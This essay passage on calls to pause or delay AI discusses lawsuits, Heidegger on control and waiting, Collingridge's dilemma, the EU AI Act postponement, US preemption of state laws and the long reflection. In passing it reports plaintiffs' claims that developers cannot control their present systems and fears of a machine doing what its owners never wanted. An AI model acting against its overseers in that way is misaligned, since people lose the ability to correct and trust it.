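In 2025 a resident of Hawaii sued OpenAI to keep its products out of the state until it demonstrated safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. This is a reasonable argument, because a ban would affect far more people than a judge can hear from. But a company in court has to answer its opponents' arguments, which it can avoid in a press release. People who oppose a slowdown can sue too. In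 September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports.

### Whether a ban is one more attempt at control

A follower of Heidegger would object to the demand for control as one more attempt to get technology "spiritually in hand". Some signatories invite this objection. Jon Wolfsthal, who has served on the US National Security Council, says in Hardin's announcement that we must ensure "we control technology and it does not control us". On Heidegger's view, a ban that ends once scientists have learned to control the machine still aims at mastery and only postpones it.

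But people can want control in a much more modest sense. They may want a technology to serve their purposes, or they may only want it not to harm anyone. The signatories want at least to prevent harm, and for now they propose to do so by not building advanced AI. Some of them even criticise the wish for mastery. Mark Beall calls superintelligence without safeguards "the ultimate expression of human hubris", which is close to something Heidegger might have written.

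They also don't think of superintelligence as a tool, and they contrast it with the tools they welcome. The plaintiffs in San Francisco go further, arguing that the companies have no reliable way to control even their present systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Heidegger denied that technology is a tool because he thought it was a way of seeing everything, while they fear that a particular machine will do things its owners never wanted. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong.

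Heidegger's objection does apply to the condition about safety. Suppose scientists agreed that a superintelligence was perfectly obedient, and its owners used it to arrange everyone's work, travel and friendships as efficiently as possible. Humanity would not be in danger of extinction, and the machine would count as safe and controllable. Yet this way of living is close to the danger that worried Heidegger more than nuclear war.

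The condition about public support covers this case, because people may withhold their support for any reason. They could say that they don't want to live as well-managed stock, and try to persuade their neighbours. A warning taken from Heidegger would then count in a public decision, alongside arguments about jobs and medicine. Heidegger gave his listeners in Messkirch no such opportunity when he told them that no commission could steer the atomic age.

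### Whether anyone can stop advanced AI

None of this would matter if nobody could stop advanced AI. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a pause. Only the point about authoritarian states bears on whether a pause is possible, and only if those states would refuse to join.

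He had gone further in January 2026, when he wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He also wrote that even slowing it down substantially was untenable, though by September he was proposing to slow it down.

Others base their doubts on what governments have said. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concludes that the slowdown won't happen. This forecast is reasonable, and it isn't fatalistic, because it depends on what two governments want and they could change their minds.

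The two governments' refusals also depend on each other, because each can point to the other as its reason to continue. If each would stop once it was sure the other had, they mainly need inspectors. If either would secretly carry on, they also need penalties that outweigh the advantage of cheating. In both cases, neither country can stop AI alone, which leaves open whether they could stop it together.

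The precedents are mixed. At a conference in Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on limits to their own experiments with DNA. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites this as a success but points out that commercial rivals, unlike scientific ones, rarely hold back. Human cloning is another encouraging case. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human being, and many countries forbid the attempt. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, a court in his own country sent him to prison, so a ban can evidently survive a violation. But governments expect AI to create great wealth and help win wars, which human cloning would not do.

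AI companies have shown that they can stop for short periods. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused the training of its model GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer. These short delays are weak evidence that every company could stop for ten years, but they do show that the pace of AI development depends on people's decisions. Amodei similarly writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

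He is therefore not a fatalist about how companies should build AI, since he wants laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Any fatalism he shows concerns only whether they should build it at all. The engineers at the dam took the same position if they let the villagers discuss the height of the wall but told them that the dam was coming anyway.

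Habermas accused Heidegger of encouraging resignation to fate. That charge fits this claim of inevitability much better than it fits the demand for a ban. In one respect it fits the claim better than it fits Heidegger, because he didn't run the technology he wrote about, while the head of an AI company who says that nobody can stop AI is talking partly about his own conduct. The plaintiffs in San Francisco make this complaint when they write that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations change what companies find profitable. He thinks the question is who should set the pace, and he doesn't want it to be Amodei.

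Amodei could answer the charge by saying what would make a pause feasible. He has already proposed that the United States coordinate with China on safety. If he named an agreement under which Anthropic would stop, his critics could start working toward it, whereas someone who thinks the invention of the transistor decided the matter can't name such an agreement.

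## Calls to wait before regulating or before building

Those who signed the 2025 statement want companies to wait to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Lawmakers can wait too, with nearly the opposite effect. When the European Parliament voted to postpone part of its own AI law, it held back rules for machines that companies are already selling. "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act," the Swedish politician Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers at the time, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

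### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that is the best argument for both kinds of waiting. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about traffic and exhaust fumes, many could no longer get to work without a car.

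The dust example supports postponing rules, since a parliament that acted early would have solved the wrong problem, but the commuters' dependence is a reason to postpone building. The dilemma doesn't show which side is right, because both ignorance and dependence are real.

Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong, and continuing to look for signs that they are. A city that isn't sure it needs a tram can run buses along the route for a year before laying track. This suggests asking of any delay whether mistakes will be easier or harder to correct when it ends.

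### Europe waits for its standards

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses borrowers. Their makers must test them, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

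The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The late standards were a good reason for some delay, because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess what an inspector will accept, and it may spend more on lawyers than on testing. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023. According to the October 2026 version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published just one standard, on quality management.

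The legislators also had to decide what would end the delay. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission first planned for the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than the present dates. Two telecommunications groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that members of parliament chose fixed dates for predictability.

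A fixed date protects job applicants better than a condition that the duties start only when the standards are ready. Companies help to write the standards, so under such a condition some of those that gain from the delay could have prolonged it. But a date is cruder, and in December 2027 companies may again face duties before all the standards are ready. Legislators who have moved the date once can also move it again.

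The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It considered the amendments technical and carried out no separate impact assessment, so there was no estimate of what applicants and borrowers might lose. Two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), were concerned about the postponement because AI is changing so quickly. A woman rejected by a hiring program in 2027 can still sue for discrimination, but her case may be harder to prove without the tests and records that the act would have required.

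EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups, objects that the delay gives companies a reason to rush systems onto the market before the deadline. The text of the regulation supports this. A company that has lawfully sold a single unit of a system before the duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A firm that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore sell that version for years. If the program proved unfair to women, the firm would have a reason not to redesign it, since a significant change would make the duties apply.

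By Collingridge's standard, this is the worst part of the postponement, because it makes a mistake harder to correct. The effect may often be small, because companies update most AI products frequently. It will last longest in old programs that nobody updates.

Much of the act applies in the meantime. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and label deepfakes, and the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. The National Law Review therefore warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, despite Kokalari's remark about a button. But a label does little for an applicant whom the program has marked down for playing softball.

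### Washington tells the states to wait

In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) recounts how they shortened it to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants. Supporters said it would encourage innovation and help the country keep pace with China. Consumer groups and several Republican governors replied that it would leave people largely unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

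Supporters of overriding state laws often say that they want a single national standard, and the case for one is reasonable. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gives the example that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages and also restrict the personal information they could use to do it. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the group's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption.

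But the 2025 proposal contained no national standard, and Congress was not about to pass one. The bar would have expired after ten years whether or not anyone had written federal rules. In the meantime, companies could have kept building and selling, and people harmed by their products would have had no new state law to turn to. Ten years is also a long time in this field, since OpenAI was founded less than ten years before the Senate voted.

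The proposed bar on state rules would also have done badly by Collingridge's standard. State legislators can try out different rules, and a bad law in Utah harms fewer people than a bad national law and is easier to repeal. The bar would have stopped these experiments in the years when lawmakers had most to learn from them.

Its supporters tried to attach a new version to the defence bill at the end of 2025 but failed. In December President Trump instead signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatening the states' funding (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

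A draft bill of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, but not on laws about how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return for the freeze, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months during those three years. The freeze and these duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

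This is a much better way to wait, because somebody protects the public in the meantime and Congress has to look at the results. Even so, 203 state lawmakers warned in a letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), that the industry would use the freeze in court to strike down other state measures. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI bill had died after the White House opposed it. He said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

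In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under that version, a state could adopt stricter rules without waiting.

Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because the states keep passing laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes this as a warning to Congress. Jung is probably right, and he has in effect applied Collingridge's dilemma to legislation. By the same reasoning, a state legislator can argue that hiring software will be harder to change once half the employers in her state depend on it.

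### A wait of centuries

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a far longer wait. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk that it will destroy itself or its future is low and stays low. It should then take its time to work out what is worth pursuing before it does anything irreversible on a vast scale, such as settling other star systems. He calls this period the long reflection. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of its length, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

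The reason for a long reflection is that people today probably make moral mistakes they can't see. In 1700 most educated Europeans saw little wrong with slavery. If they had been able to build their values into institutions that nobody could ever change, people would still be living with the result. According to Prospect, MacAskill compares the present to molten glass and worries about "value lock-in", the point at which the glass hardens and some set of values shapes the future indefinitely. His comparison resembles Collingridge's dilemma, and the long reflection resembles Collingridge's advice, since it would keep humanity able to correct itself.

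MacAskill and Ord are waiting for a well-founded view of what is valuable, but it is much less clear how anyone would know that humanity had found one. Philosophers have argued about the good life for some 2,500 years without settling the question. Even universal agreement wouldn't show that a view was well founded, because people may agree out of fear or because they have all heard only one side. The long reflection therefore has a less definite end condition than the European postponement, which at least has a date.

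Ordinary life would go on meanwhile, including science, politics and any reform that people could undo. Waiting would forfeit few opportunities. Because the universe is expanding, the share of it that travellers from Earth could ever reach shrinks by roughly one part in five billion each year, so a delay of ten thousand years would reduce that share by about one part in 500,000.

The reflection would do more harm to those who lived through it. Someone would have to stop an impatient country or company from launching its ships early, and an authority strong enough to do this for thousands of years could easily suppress the debate it was meant to protect. Other victims, such as farmed animals, might not be able to take part in that debate. If people concluded after five centuries that factory farming had been a terrible wrong, they could close the farms, but they could not reverse what the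 delay had done to the animals. MacAskill and Ord don't forbid anyone to close the farms sooner, but a rule against irreversible steps does not by itself oblige anyone to do so.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether humanity could ever reach a long reflection. A related objection, also recorded on the EA Forum, is that making humanity safe and keeping its moral options open can't be two separate stages. A world government might be the surest protection against nuclear war or dangerous AI, but setting one up could lock in the values that people were supposed to reflect on afterwards. Superintelligence adds to the problem, because if companies build it in the next decade, the largest irreversible step may come before the reflection has begun. Anyone who believes in the long reflection therefore has a strong reason to call for some delay now.

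### Waiting without an object

Heidegger's dialogue on releasement distinguishes awaiting, in which people know what they expect, from waiting, in which they leave that open. The European legislators are awaiting standards, and Obernolte and Trahan were awaiting a date, so Heidegger's idea of waiting can't support either of them. If the legislators had said they were waiting in his sense, nobody could have told them the standards were late or asked whether sixteen months was too long.

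Supporters of the ten-year bar wanted companies to develop AI quickly and without interruption during those years. This was a definite aim, so they were not practising what Heidegger calls openness to the mystery, though the bar may look closer to his thinking since no national law was in sight.

The long reflection has more in common with Heidegger's waiting. Nobody knows what people would conclude, and MacAskill and Ord want them to be ready for an answer that overturns their present values. But they would wait by arguing, which Heidegger thought could not reach what matters most, and they can say which actions people should put off. A deeper difference is that humanity would be putting off a project that the EA Forum describes as "arranging the universe's resources". This is a very clear example of Gestell, because it treats whole galaxies as standing reserve for a purpose not yet chosen.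 Heidegger's followers could make a real contribution by asking whether the stars are resources at all, and it counts in favour of the long reflection that it allows this question.

Whether a wait with no end condition favours whatever is already under way depends on who has to stop. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force, and although a few countries hunt anyway, it has helped the whales far more than the whalers. An open-ended wait would also save the valley if the power company could not pour concrete until it was over, but the villagers will lose their houses if the company may go on building while they wait.

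Heidegger asked his readers and listeners to wait, but he never asked engineers to stop. If a government made this waiting its policy, it would delay only the people who might have objected, and the companies already building would gain the most. The suspicion of quietism is therefore correct when his waiting is treated as government policy.

One can reply that Heidegger never offered waiting as a policy. The speakers in the dialogue are discussing what thinking is. When the *Spiegel* interviewers protested that citizens have to decide here and now, he told them he could not help. It would be unfair to blame him if a lobbyist quoted him to delay a law. A member of parliament could wait in his sense during an evening walk and vote for strict rules the next morning without contradicting anything he says about waiting.

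This reply is sound, but it applies to everyone who wants to use Heidegger. His waiting no more supports postponing superintelligence than it supports postponing the AI Act, so campaigners for a ban have to rely on their own reasons. The reply also doesn't cover everything he said. When he told the people of Messkirch that no commission or conference could brake the atomic age, he was talking about what people can achieve by acting together. A parliament that believed him might still postpone a law, but it would have little reason to care when the delay ended.
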